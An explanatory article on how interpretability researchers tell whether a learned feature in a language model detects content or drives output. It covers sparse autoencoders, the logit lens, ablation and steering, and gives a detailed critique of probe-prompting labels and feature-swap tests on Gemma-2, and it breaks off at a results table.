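# Metrics for judging whether a learned feature in a neural network detects content or drives output

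## How a feature reads from and writes to a language model

A learned feature is a unit or direction inside a neural network that becomes active on some inputs and alters the computation that follows. In a language model, a feature may detect something about the text so far, such as the presence of the word "primary", or it may make a particular next word, such as "hair", more likely. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, use features to understand what a model is computing and to change how it behaves. For both purposes, they need to know whether a feature detects content or drives output. Nearly all the measurements on this question come from open language models with up to about nine billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

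Both examples come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which describes a "primary" feature in layer 8 and a "hair" feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. Understanding how the two features differ requires a rough picture of how the model works.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It treats the name "Carol" as one token but splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole". The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries.

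The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). This sum is the residual stream, which layers "read from" and "write to".

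After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If "hair" has a logit of 5.0, "dress" has 4.0, and all other tokens have far lower logits, the model gives "hair" a probability of about 73%.

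### Sparse autoencoders

The individual neurons of a model are poor units for explanation, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore smears each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the smearing. It takes the vector x from one layer's residual stream and computes

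z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here z is a list of feature activations, W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training pushes x̂ to resemble x while keeping most entries of z at zero. A typical training objective is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises feature activations, and λ sets the balance between them. z is usually far longer than x. Arad and colleagues, for example, used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

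For a single feature *i* the equations come apart into two steps. Call column *i* of W_enc the encoder vector e_i, and row *i* of W_dec the decoder vector d_i. Then

z_i = σ(x · e_i + b_i), and the feature's share of x̂ is z_i d_i.

The product x · e_i measures how strongly the residual stream points along the encoder vector. If the product is 4 and the offset b_i is −1, the feature fires with activation 3 and contributes three times its decoder vector. If the product is 0.5 with the same offset, the feature stays off. The decoder vector does not affect whether the feature fires, and the encoder vector affects how much of the decoder vector the feature contributes but not its direction.

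In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) call the encoder vector a "key" and the decoder vector a "value", by analogy with a memory that matches a key and retrieves a value. The two vectors often point in similar but not identical directions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, with early layers as low as 0.55. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values.

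A feature's input role and output role are therefore separate. The input role is what in the text activates the feature, and a feature with such a role detects content. The output role is how the feature affects the choice of the next token.

The model runs without the SAE, which researchers fit afterwards to describe it. A feature therefore "writes" only in the sense that its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, accounts for part of the residual stream, and changing that part changes what later layers receive.

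A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it reads an MLP's input and reconstructs the MLP's output, rather than reconstructing the vector it reads. Its features therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

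Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. They label some of these "say X" features because they promote the token X. For example, when the model has to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a "say DAG" feature is active just before the answer. The "hair" feature in Gemma-2 is the same kind of feature.

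### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens as a way to look at a model's half-finished predictions: take the vector from a middle layer and apply the unembedding to it, as if it were the final one. In GPT-2 the earliest layers often gave nonsense, and the later ones gave guesses that settled on the final prediction. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same operation to a feature's decoder vector:

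ℓ_i = d_i W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. (In practice many researchers also apply the model's final normalisation step first.) The result is a score for every token. If the score for "hair" is 0.8 and the score for "dress" is 0, then each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit of "hair" and leaves "dress" alone. At activation 3 the feature adds 2.4.

The highest-scoring tokens give a quick summary of what a feature promotes. For the "hair" feature, the top five are all spellings of "hair" and "hairs". Other features affect whole classes of tokens. In GPT-2 small, Bloom and Lin found one that promotes verbs ending in "-ing", and others that split much of the vocabulary by whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter.

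The logit lens captures a feature's direct effect, the part of its contribution that travels down the residual stream unchanged. It leaves out the indirect effect, which arises when later layers read the feature and write something else in response. For one layer-1 feature, Lee and colleagues show that the logit lens gives fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless", but adding an estimate of the indirect effect changes the list to "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film". The logit lens also works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) could not use it to get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo.

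The "primary" feature does not make the model write "primary", even though its top logit-lens tokens are all versions of that word. A likely reason is that Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Because of this, a direction that represents the current word as "primary" can look the same through the logit lens as a direction that makes the model write "primary" next. Researchers have to intervene on the running model to distinguish them.

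### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature's contribution during a forward pass, that is, while the model processes a text. Setting z_i to zero amounts to subtracting the feature's share from the residual stream:

x′ = x − z_i d_i

In the earlier case, "hair" is at 5.0 and "dress" is at 4.0, and a "hair" feature supplies 2.4 of the 5.0. If no later layer reacts, ablating that feature lowers "hair" to 2.6 and its probability from 73% to about 20%, so the model writes "dress".

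Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled for model activations in general, since zero has no special meaning there. This objection to using zero is weaker for sparse features, which are already zero on most tokens.

Ablation can only test what a feature writes. Liu and Deng acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, since zeroing an activation removes the decoder's contribution but leaves any claim about the encoder untested. Deleting the "primary" feature could never show that the word "primary" activates it. Testing that requires running text through the model and seeing where the feature fires.

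Steering goes the other way and raises the activation. Arad and colleagues use the rule

z_i′ = z_i + s · z_max

where z_max is the highest activation of any feature on the prompt and s is a steering factor that the researcher chooses. Suppose the "hair" feature is off, "hair" has a logit of 1.0 and "dress" has 4.0. Raising the activation from 0 to 6 adds 4.8 to "hair", whose probability goes from about 5% to about 86%.

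The dose matters a good deal. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of 29 features in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, factors between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage on a general-knowledge test, and accuracy fell sharply outside that range. (Steering factors are not comparable between studies, as each defines its own scale.)

Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2 with each of the two features on the prompt "She saw a". At a well-chosen steering strength, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At a high strength, it produced "hair" over and over. The "primary" feature had no visible effect at a low strength. At a medium strength, the model wrote a sentence about a teacher. They also count this as no effect, although a teacher has some connection to primary school. At a high strength, the model repeated "school",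 as if the previous word had been "primary".

That last result suggests that the feature signals to the later layers which word the model has just read, and those layers then respond as they normally would after that word. So the "primary" feature can change the output through its input role, and it promotes a different word from the one it represents.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation removes a feature, and if the output changes, the feature was necessary for that output on that prompt. Steering adds a feature, and if this produces the output, the feature was sufficient in that setting. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this distinction for activation patching, a related technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another, and they stress that neither property implies the other.

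Logic gates show how adding a component can have a different effect from removing it. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the answer, so adding one produces it, but removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. In an AND gate, both are needed. For example, in a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Removing either word's contribution loses the answer, but supplying only one does not bring it back.

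OR-type redundancy also occurs in real models, where some components do more when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. With that much compensation in the toy example, the ablation would lower the "hair" logit by only 0.72 instead of 2.4. The logit would end at 4.28, still ahead of "dress", and a researcher who looked only at the chosen word would conclude that the feature did nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally, for a simplified model with a single block, that the effect of patching a component in and the effect of ablating it depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

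Steering tests of sufficiency also have a weakness, because a large steering factor can push a feature to values it never reaches on ordinary text. If the model then writes "hair", the test shows that the feature can cause that output. Ablation is needed to test whether the model relies on the feature when it writes "hair" without steering.

### Why the two roles need separate tests

Researchers commonly label a feature by describing what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. Such a label describes only the feature's input role. Someone searching these labels for a feature that makes a model write about primary schools might well pick the "primary" feature and find that it has very little effect on the output. The "hair" feature would be hard to find this way because, in the sample Arad and colleagues used for scoring, its strongest activations never fell on the "hair"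 tokens it promotes.

Steering a feature can also have effects that its label doesn't suggest. When Anthropic raised the steering factor from −5 to 5 for a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias, the model's gender bias score on a standard test rose by 10%. Its age bias score rose by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on discussions of age bias. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature about immigration.

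Even a label that combines triggers with logit-lens tokens can fail to show how a feature affects output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in informal research notes from Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*), compare two features that both fire on the word "green" in similar passages and have green-related tokens at the top of their logit-lens lists. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second changed nothing. The second feature turned out to feed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue), so it did have an effect on output that the first prompt had not revealed.

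Most of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled leaned clearly toward either detecting content or driving output, but a few did both. One in layer 18 of the smaller Gemma-2 model fires on "contact" and, when steered, makes the model write "lenses". A feature may also do neither, at least for single words. In the middle layers of Gemma-2, the typical feature showed little sign of either role, and some features change which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to without representing any input word or favouring any output word.

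## Peak statistics across probe prompts

One way to guess a feature's role with little compute is to run the model on several short texts and record where the feature is most active. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) turned this idea into a set of statistics and rules that sort features into roles without ablation or steering. The statistics for one feature make up its Cross-Prompt Activation Signature. In June 2026, Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo revised the work as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* and also tested the labels with about 45,000 interventions. Both versions use a public cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features to study the 26-layer, two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model.

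### Attribution graphs and supernodes

The method starts from an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's next token. The nodes are features, prompt tokens, candidate output tokens, and errors, which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge gives the influence of a source feature on a target feature in a later layer, as described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs. The software computes the edges with the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on this prompt, so the graph leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing what later layers attend to.

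A common example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and researchers hope to find features for both steps in the graph. This is difficult because there are so many features. Birardi and Paulo rank them by their influence on the output and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence, 95% by default. Even after this cut, the Dallas graph has 1,182 features.

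To make such a graph readable, researchers merge features that seem to do the same job into a supernode with a name such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". Doing this by hand takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates the step by giving a language model descriptions of the features and having it group them. This recovered a supernode for the intermediate step, the state, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Probe prompting instead groups features by how they respond to new texts.

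### Why one prompt is ambiguous

The model computes its next token from the vector at the last token of the prompt, which is "is" in the Dallas example. A feature that directly raises the logit of "Austin" therefore has to be active on "is". But a feature that detects the verb "is" will also be active there, and so might a feature that registers that the sentence is about Texas, because attention can carry that information forward from "Dallas". We can't tell from this one prompt which of these a feature is doing.

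Birardi addresses this with probe prompts, which keep roughly the same sentence pattern and vary the content. A language model lists the main concepts in the original (seed) prompt and writes a probe for each, and a person checks the results. The worked examples use four or five probes. For the Dallas graph, three of the five state facts about places: "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The fourth defines a capital as the seat of government and ends with "is the capital city". The fifth, about containment, reads "the state in which a city is located is the state containing".

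The software runs the model on each complete probe and records every feature's activation at every token. A feature that detects "Texas" should be most active on "Texas" wherever the word appears, while a feature that promotes "Austin" should be most active just before "Austin". A feature that detects "is" should be most active on "is", but the probes test this poorly because in all five, the word the probe is about comes soon after "is". Birardi mentions the general risk that a feature can look consistent on "is" by coincidence if every probe contains "is".

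### What the signature measures

A feature's peak token in a probe is the token on which it has the highest activation, ignoring the beginning-of-text marker. Its peak consistency is the share of probes in which it peaks on its most common peak token. If a feature peaks on "Texas" in four probes and on "Dallas" in the fifth, its peak consistency is 4/5, or 0.8, and it has two distinct peak tokens.

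Other measures depend on dividing all words into functional tokens, such as "is", "the" and "of", and semantic tokens, such as "Texas" and "capital". Functional confidence is the share of a feature's peaks that fall on functional tokens, and semantic confidence is the share on semantic tokens. The feature in the example has a functional confidence of 0 and a semantic confidence of 1.

A feature's peak doesn't show whether its activation on another token was nearly as high. A feature with an activation of 60 on "is" and 59 on "Texas" has the same peak as one with 60 on "is" and 0 on "Texas". The functional-versus-semantic percentage distinguishes them by comparing each feature's highest activation on any functional token with its highest on any semantic token. The difference, as a percentage of the larger value, is about 2% for the first feature and 100% for the second. The 2025 paper is less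 clear about this measure and in places describes it as the percentage of peaks on functional tokens, which would make it almost the same as functional confidence.

The last measure, sparsity, shows how concentrated the activation is within a probe:

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

Here the mean is the average activation over the probe's tokens. If a feature has an activation of 8 on one of eight tokens and 0 on the others, the mean is 1 and the sparsity is 7/8, or 0.875. If it has the same activation on every token, the sparsity is 0. The software takes the median over the probes.

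Under this formula, a feature that is active on only one of n tokens has a sparsity of 1 − 1/n, so even a perfectly sharp feature scores lower on a short probe than on a long one. If a feature never activates on a probe, its sparsity there is 0/0, which is undefined, so the software needs a convention for this case.

A figure caption in the 2025 paper instead defines sparsity as the median fraction of tokens with zero activation. The two definitions can give very different results. A feature with an activation of 20 on one token and 1 on nine others has a sparsity of about 0.86 (sharp) by the formula and 0 (completely diffuse) by the caption.

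Birardi also records how similar each activation pattern is to the one on the seed prompt, how far it departs from a baseline, and what fraction of tokens have high activations, but does not use these measures in the thresholds for the roles.

### The rules for the four roles

The program goes through these rules from top to bottom and assigns the first role that fits.

| Role | Intended meaning | Conditions |
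|---|---|---|
| Semantic (Dictionary) | Detects one particular word | Peak consistency at least 0.80, and at most one distinct peak token |
| Say-X | Promotes the output X | Functional-versus-semantic percentage at least 50%, functional confidence at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Responds to a whole phrase that links concepts | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Semantic (Concept) | Detects a family of related words | Layer 3 or earlier, or semantic confidence at least 0.50 |

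The two Semantic roles and the Relationship role are guesses that a feature detects content, and Say-X is a guess that it drives output. The 2025 version also required a feature to meet its conditions on at least 60% of the probes, which left 5–10% of the candidates without a group.

Birardi set the thresholds by hand after several days of annotating printed activations. The main text of the 2025 paper describes this as refinement on held-out examples, but according to an appendix, all the tuning used prompts that also appear in the evaluation. The advantage of fixed rules over a trained classifier is that anyone can trace why a feature got its label and check the rules on paper.

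### Functional words and the search for X

The list of functional tokens covers forms of "be", articles, demonstratives, prepositions, conjunctions, relative words such as "which", and auxiliary verbs. Birardi says it has about 87 words. The groups printed in the paper contain 69 different words, and the full list is in a configuration file.

When a Say-X feature peaks on a functional token, the program looks for the nearest semantic token within seven tokens and uses it as the X. It searches forward from "is", "has", "the" and most prepositions. For example, if a feature peaks on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", the program finds "Austin" and labels the feature "Say (Austin)". It searches in both directions from conjunctions and punctuation, and it is supposed to search backward from "of" and the possessive "'s".

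The backward search makes little sense for an output feature. At "of" in "capital of Texas", the model is predicting the next word. A feature active there could promote "Texas", but "capital" is already in the text. Birardi notes that the code searches forward from "of" and lists this as a known issue, though for naming outputs the error seems to be in the specification rather than the code.

Searching up to seven tokens ahead also means that a "Say" label can name a token that does not come next. A feature that peaks on "is" in "is the capital city" is named "Say (capital)", although the next token is "the". The feature could still help produce "capital" one step later, through attention, but the peak does not show that it does. Multi-token names cause a smaller problem, since "New York" becomes "Say (New)".

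The program takes the X in "Say (X)" from the text of the probe and does not check the feature's decoder vectors or the model's predictions. A feature might detect that a sentence about Texas has reached the point where a city should be named, but have no effect on the logit of "Austin". The program would still name it "Say (Austin)" because it would peak on "is", just before "Austin".

This problem occurs in practice, as shown by Birardi and Paulo's comparison of the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, where the answer is "Sacramento". Of the features in both graphs, 119 keep the same name and 29 change it, including 15 that change from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Birardi and Paulo regard these changes as appropriate because each name matches the answer in its own graph. But a feature has the same decoder vectors in both graphs, so its direct effect can't favour "Austin" in one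 and "Sacramento" in the other. It may promote city names in general, the names of capitals, or neither, and "Say (Austin)" is too specific a description in all three cases.

The word list also ties the method to English. When Birardi ran the English probes on the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the activations were incoherent and the method produced no valid groups. This was partly because "est" was not on the list, so the program would treat a peak on it as a peak on a content word. French probes and a longer list of words to ignore improved the result, but Birardi still considers the method unreliable outside English. Computer code and mathematics would probably need their own lists, with items such as "return" or "=".

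### Two features worked by hand

The rules work as intended on feature 74108 in layer 20, named "Say (capital)". Two of its three peaks fall on "is" and one on "the", so its peak consistency is 0.67 and it has two distinct peak tokens. It therefore fails both conditions of the Dictionary rule and goes on to the Say-X rule.

The feature's three peaks are all on functional tokens, so its functional confidence is 1.0. It is in layer 20, well past the cut-off at layer 7. To reach 50% on the functional-versus-semantic percentage, its highest activation on a content word must be no more than half its highest on a functional word. Its sparsity is about 0.87, so its average activation is about 13% of its peak. The highest value in the 2025 plot of this feature, 63.31, is immediately before the word "capital", which gives the feature its name.

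The 2025 text calls the 0.90 condition "functional consistency", which could mean that the feature must always peak on the same functional token. "Say (capital)" would then score 0.67 and fail, so the example only works if the condition counts peaks on any functional token.

The peak on "the" is the most informative of the three, because a feature that only detected "is" should peak on "is" in a probe that contains both words. The probes give fairly good evidence that this feature has something to do with the word "capital" coming up, but the activations can't show whether it makes the model more likely to write "capital".

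By contrast, the feature "(Capital) related" has a sparsity of about 0.30 on the second probe, so its average activation is about 70% of its peak. A feature that was equally active on some tokens and inactive on the rest would get this score if it were active on about 70% of the probe's tokens. "(Capital) related" counts as a Relationship feature if its median sparsity across all probes is also below 0.45 and neither of the two earlier rules applies.

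With activation spread this widely, the peak token carries little information, because a small change could move the peak to another word. For Relationship features, the program therefore adds up the activation on each content word over all the probes and names the feature after the word with the highest total. In the pilot study of the Dallas graph, a feature with the same name had totals of 101.8 for "capital", 97.8 for "containing" and 92.9 for "seat", so the program named it for capitals rather than containment on the basis of a 4% difference.

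### A feature that always peaks on "is"

The rules can mislabel a feature that is more consistent than "Say (capital)". A hypothetical feature in layer 20 that peaks on "is" in all five probes has a peak consistency of 1.0 and one distinct peak token, so it satisfies the Dictionary rule. As printed, that rule does not check whether the peak token is functional or semantic. The program stops at the first rule that fits, so it labels the feature a detector of the word "is" without testing the Say-X rule, which the feature could pass with perfect functional confidence.

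This is strange because a feature that always prepares the answer at "is" would be a better candidate for Say-X than one that alternates between "is" and "the". An output feature gets the Dictionary label unless the probes happen to place different functional words before the answer.

The 2025 version described a weighted score for choosing between roles when a feature fitted several. The weights were 0.4 for peak consistency, 0.3 for role-specific confidence, 0.2 for layer and 0.1 for sparsity. The hypothetical feature would score equally on consistency under either label, but its semantic confidence is 0 and its functional confidence is 1. A late layer also favours Say-X, so Say-X would have the higher score. A strictly ordered set of rules lacks this safeguard because it doesn't compare scores across roles.

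A real feature called "Say (founder)", whose activations appear in the 2026 revision, comes close to this case. Whether it satisfies the Dictionary rule depends on two points the rule leaves open: whether the seed prompt counts alongside the probes, and whether a probe counts if the feature does not activate on it.

These choices can change how a feature is classified. Suppose a feature peaks on "is" in three probes and is silent on a fourth. If the silent probe is excluded, peak consistency is 3/3 and the feature is classified as a Dictionary detector. Including it lowers peak consistency to 3/4, which is below 0.80, so the feature moves on to the Say-X rule. The feature also moves on if the seed prompt counts and the feature peaks on "the" there, because it then has two distinct peak tokens.

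Silent probes may be meant to count, since otherwise a feature with a single distinct peak token would always have a peak consistency of 1, and the 0.80 threshold would never exclude anything.

The released program may still label features correctly. It might check the token type at an earlier stage, or count prompts in a way that avoids the problem. In the Dallas pilot, it gave the name "Say (Austin)" to eleven features that peaked on "is" and "the", so it does not put every such feature in the Dictionary group. But another researcher could not confidently reproduce the labels from the printed rules alone.

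### How the layer cut-off affects the Say-X label

The Say-X rule sensibly excludes every feature before layer 7. In layer 0, very little information from the rest of the sentence has reached the position of "is", so a feature that always peaks there probably responds to the word itself. The Dallas pilot had seven such features in layer 0, and the program put them in a supernode called "is".

But the cut-off also means that the label can't be used as evidence of where output features are. Birardi checked 39 features from the Dallas graph against the Oakland graph and found that 25 carried over, with similar activation patterns in both. The average layer was 6.3 for these features and 16.4 for the 14 that did not carry over, most of which were Say-X features. The 2025 paper concludes that early layers contain a general backbone and that late layers specialise in promoting particular outputs.

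The difference in depth between the two sets of features does not depend on the labels, although it was measured on only one pair of prompts. The claim that output promotion happens late is weaker, because the rules exclude output features in the first seven layers from the Say-X label. The "Say (Austin)" group in the pilot runs from layer 7 to layer 22, so it starts at the earliest layer the rules allow. Similar features may exist in earlier layers under other names.

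### Whether the groups hold together

In the 2025 paper, Birardi tested the groups on a prompt about Michael Jordan, which the model completes with "basketball". He compared three ways of grouping the same features: by the rules, by the cosine similarity of their activations, and by how close they are in layer and influence. The main score was again peak-token consistency, but this time it measured how often the features in a group peak on the same token as each other. The rule-based groups scored 0.425, compared with 0.183 for cosine similarity and 0.301 for layer and influence. The scores for similarity of activation patterns within a group were 0.762, 0.130 and 0.415, in the same order.

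These numbers favour the rules for reasons that have little to do with whether the roles are correct. The rules sort features largely by their peak tokens, and the names used to group them come from those peaks or the words next to them, so the resulting groups are likely to agree on peak tokens. The cosine method also used activations from the seed prompt only, while the rules used all the probes. Birardi chose the cosine method's settings to make the clusters compact, not to make their peaks agree. The comparison covered only one prompt and included no test of statistical significance.

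Even at a score of 0.425, more than half of the peaks in a typical group fall on some other token. This is not necessarily a fault, because "Say (Austin)" features can peak on either "is" or "the", and a Relationship group has no characteristic peak. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a group has a common function.

The 2026 revision provides better evidence that the signatures measure something stable. Birardi and Paulo wrote five differently worded prompts for each of 97 entities in four domains (US states, books, products and paintings). Depending on the domain, a feature's peak token agreed across wordings 85–98% of the time, and the token's type (functional or semantic) agreed 93–99% of the time. Slightly rewording the prompt is therefore unlikely to change a label based on peaks.

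Labels were less consistent between entities. For US states, 7.3% of the features shared by two graphs ended up in supernodes with unrelated meanings. For books the figure was 39.7%, which Birardi and Paulo attribute mainly to their keyword matching, which handles literary names like "Anna Karenina" poorly. That explanation is plausible, and it also means much of the label depends on string matching.

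### Clusters and thresholds

Birardi and Paulo also asked whether the four roles correspond to natural groups of features. They collected the signatures of about 8,000 features from the four domains and ran several clustering algorithms, which group features without using the rules. One algorithm found 13 clusters instead of four, another found about 8, and a statistical criterion for choosing among mixture models selected 10.

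The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the clusters match the roles. It is 1 when two ways of dividing the same items are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The index was about 0.51 when the clustering algorithm had to form four clusters, and 0.62 with about ten. The four-cluster results varied considerably between domains, from 0.24 for paintings and 0.35 for US states to 0.60 for products.

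The Dictionary group split into two separate regions in every domain. Some features enter this group through a fallback for cases that fit none of the main rules, and Birardi and Paulo think this mixes two populations. They describe the four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure, which seems fair. But the clustering used the same measurements as the rules, so some agreement is unsurprising. If Say-X features form a tight group, this shows that late features with peaks on functional words resemble each other on these measures, but it is not independent evidence that they promote outputs.

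The revision's limitations section lists sensitivity to the thresholds as unmeasured, but an appendix reports that when Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds up or down by 10%, between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features changed role. The statement in the limitations section may be left over from the 2025 version, in which the test was still a plan.

The small changes rule out the possibility that a large share of features sit right at the edge of a category. But with so few probes, some of the measures can take only a few values, and a 10% change in the threshold may not cross any of them. For example, moving the functional-confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.81 or 0.99 makes no difference to a feature with five or fewer peaks, because the highest share it can have below 1 is 4/5. The ±10% test also doesn't cover using a different set of probes, using another list of functional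 words or adding a check for token type to the Dictionary rule, any of which could change far more labels than a 10% shift in a threshold.

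## Testing peak-based labels by swapping features

If the model uses the features grouped as "Texas" to represent Texas, then replacing them with features for California should change its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had grouped and named the features by hand.

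Probe prompting produces the groups automatically, so Birardi and Paulo could repeat the swap for thousands of pairs. They report 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B (45,596 in the conference abstract). The prompts ask for the capital of the US state containing a given city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the painter of a painting. Within each domain, they tried to change each entity's answer to that of every other entity, which gives 2,450 pairs for the 50 states, 90 for the 10 books, 132 for the 12 products and 90 for the 10 paintings. The other interventions are controls and repeated attempts with different settings.

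### One swap, step by step

Each prompt involves three concepts, which Birardi and Paulo call fields. In "The capital of the state containing Colorado Springs is", the input field is the city, Colorado Springs. The intermediate field is the state, Colorado, which the prompt doesn't mention. The answer field is the capital, Denver.

Suppose we want the model to answer as if the city were Detroit. The software takes the attribution graph for Colorado Springs and suppresses the supernodes whose names match the chosen fields, such as "Colorado" and "Denver". It then takes the matching supernodes from Detroit's graph, such as "Michigan" and "Say (Lansing)", and amplifies their features. For each feature, it adds

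M · v · d

to the residual stream, where v is the feature's original activation, d is its decoder vector and M is a multiplier. (The software does this at every layer the feature writes to, using that layer's decoder vector.)

The default multiplier is −2 for suppression and 20 for amplification. By Birardi and Paulo's formula, suppression reverses a feature's contribution, although they describe it as driving the contribution close to zero. A Colorado feature with activation 3 contributes 3d, and adding −6d leaves −3d, which pushes the model away from Colorado. Amplifying a Detroit feature with activation 3 adds 60d, far more than the feature would add on ordinary text.

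The model then generates ten tokens. Its attention patterns can change during the swap, so the result includes effects that the attribution graph leaves out.

In this example, the software swapped the state and capital fields. "Denver" disappeared from the model's predictions, and "Lansing" rose from rank 342 to rank 1, although its probability never rose above about 25%. A swap between two novels worked much better. The prompt was about Holden Caulfield, the narrator of J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the target was Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*. After the software suppressed 11 features and amplified 63, the model gave "Suzanne" a probability of about 95% as the first token and then named the right book.

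If a swap fails at a multiplier of 20, the software tries seven values between 0.1 and 20, then searches the range in which the model's predictions change fastest. Lower values often work better. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Ohio to Oklahoma at 20, the model began its answer with "AddTagHelper", a piece of programming code, but the swap succeeded at 5. Multipliers of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes on 80 pairs that had nearly worked.

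### Hit rate and logit margin

The hit rate is the share of pairs for which the target's answer appears in the model's output. According to an appendix, an output counts as a hit if it contains the full answer, if its first token is part of the answer ("Mark" for "Mark Zuckerberg"), or if it contains any content word of the answer with at least three letters ("Harper" for "Nelle Harper Lee"). Birardi and Paulo chose this rule after reading outputs counted as misses under a stricter rule and finding that most were correct. They don't describe a similar check for false hits, but they score the controls by the same rule.

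The other main measure, the logit margin, compares the target's answer with the other answers in its domain:

margin = max over t of [ℓ_target(t) − max ℓ_other(t)]

Here t runs over the positions in the continuation, and ℓ is the logit of the first token of an answer. If "Lansing" has a logit of 15 at some position and the highest-scoring other capital has 12, the margin there is 3. The software keeps the largest margin at any position, which tends to raise the measure even when a swap has done nothing useful. A positive margin is therefore weak evidence that the swap worked unless it is well above the margin for a control.

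The two measures can disagree because the margin covers only words that are answers in the dataset. In a swap from Utah to Iowa, the margin was +14.0, but the model rambled about Utah and never named Des Moines. A swap can also count as a hit when its effect is weak. One swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies* was a hit even though "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained the more likely name through most of the continuation.

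### Random features and influential features

Adding large vectors to the residual stream will change a model's output whatever the vectors represent. To find out how much the labels matter, Birardi and Paulo compared the labelled features with two kinds of control.

The matched random control uses the same number of features in each layer as the labelled swap. If the labelled swap amplifies ten features in layer 20, the control amplifies ten random features in that layer. The software draws the control features from outside all the supernodes related to the concepts in that domain, three times for each pair.

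A random set may fail because its features have little influence on the output. The influence-matched control addresses this with node influence, the attribution graph's estimate of how much a feature contributes to the output logit through all its paths. The software ranks the features in each graph by node influence and takes them from the top until their total matches the labelled set's. If the labelled set has ten features with an influence of 0.01 each, and the top features in the graph have influences of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the control uses only those three. The software selects features separately for suppression and amplification, and ignores their names.

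| Domain | Labelled: hits | Labelled: margin | Random: hits | Random: margin | Influence: hits | Influence: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
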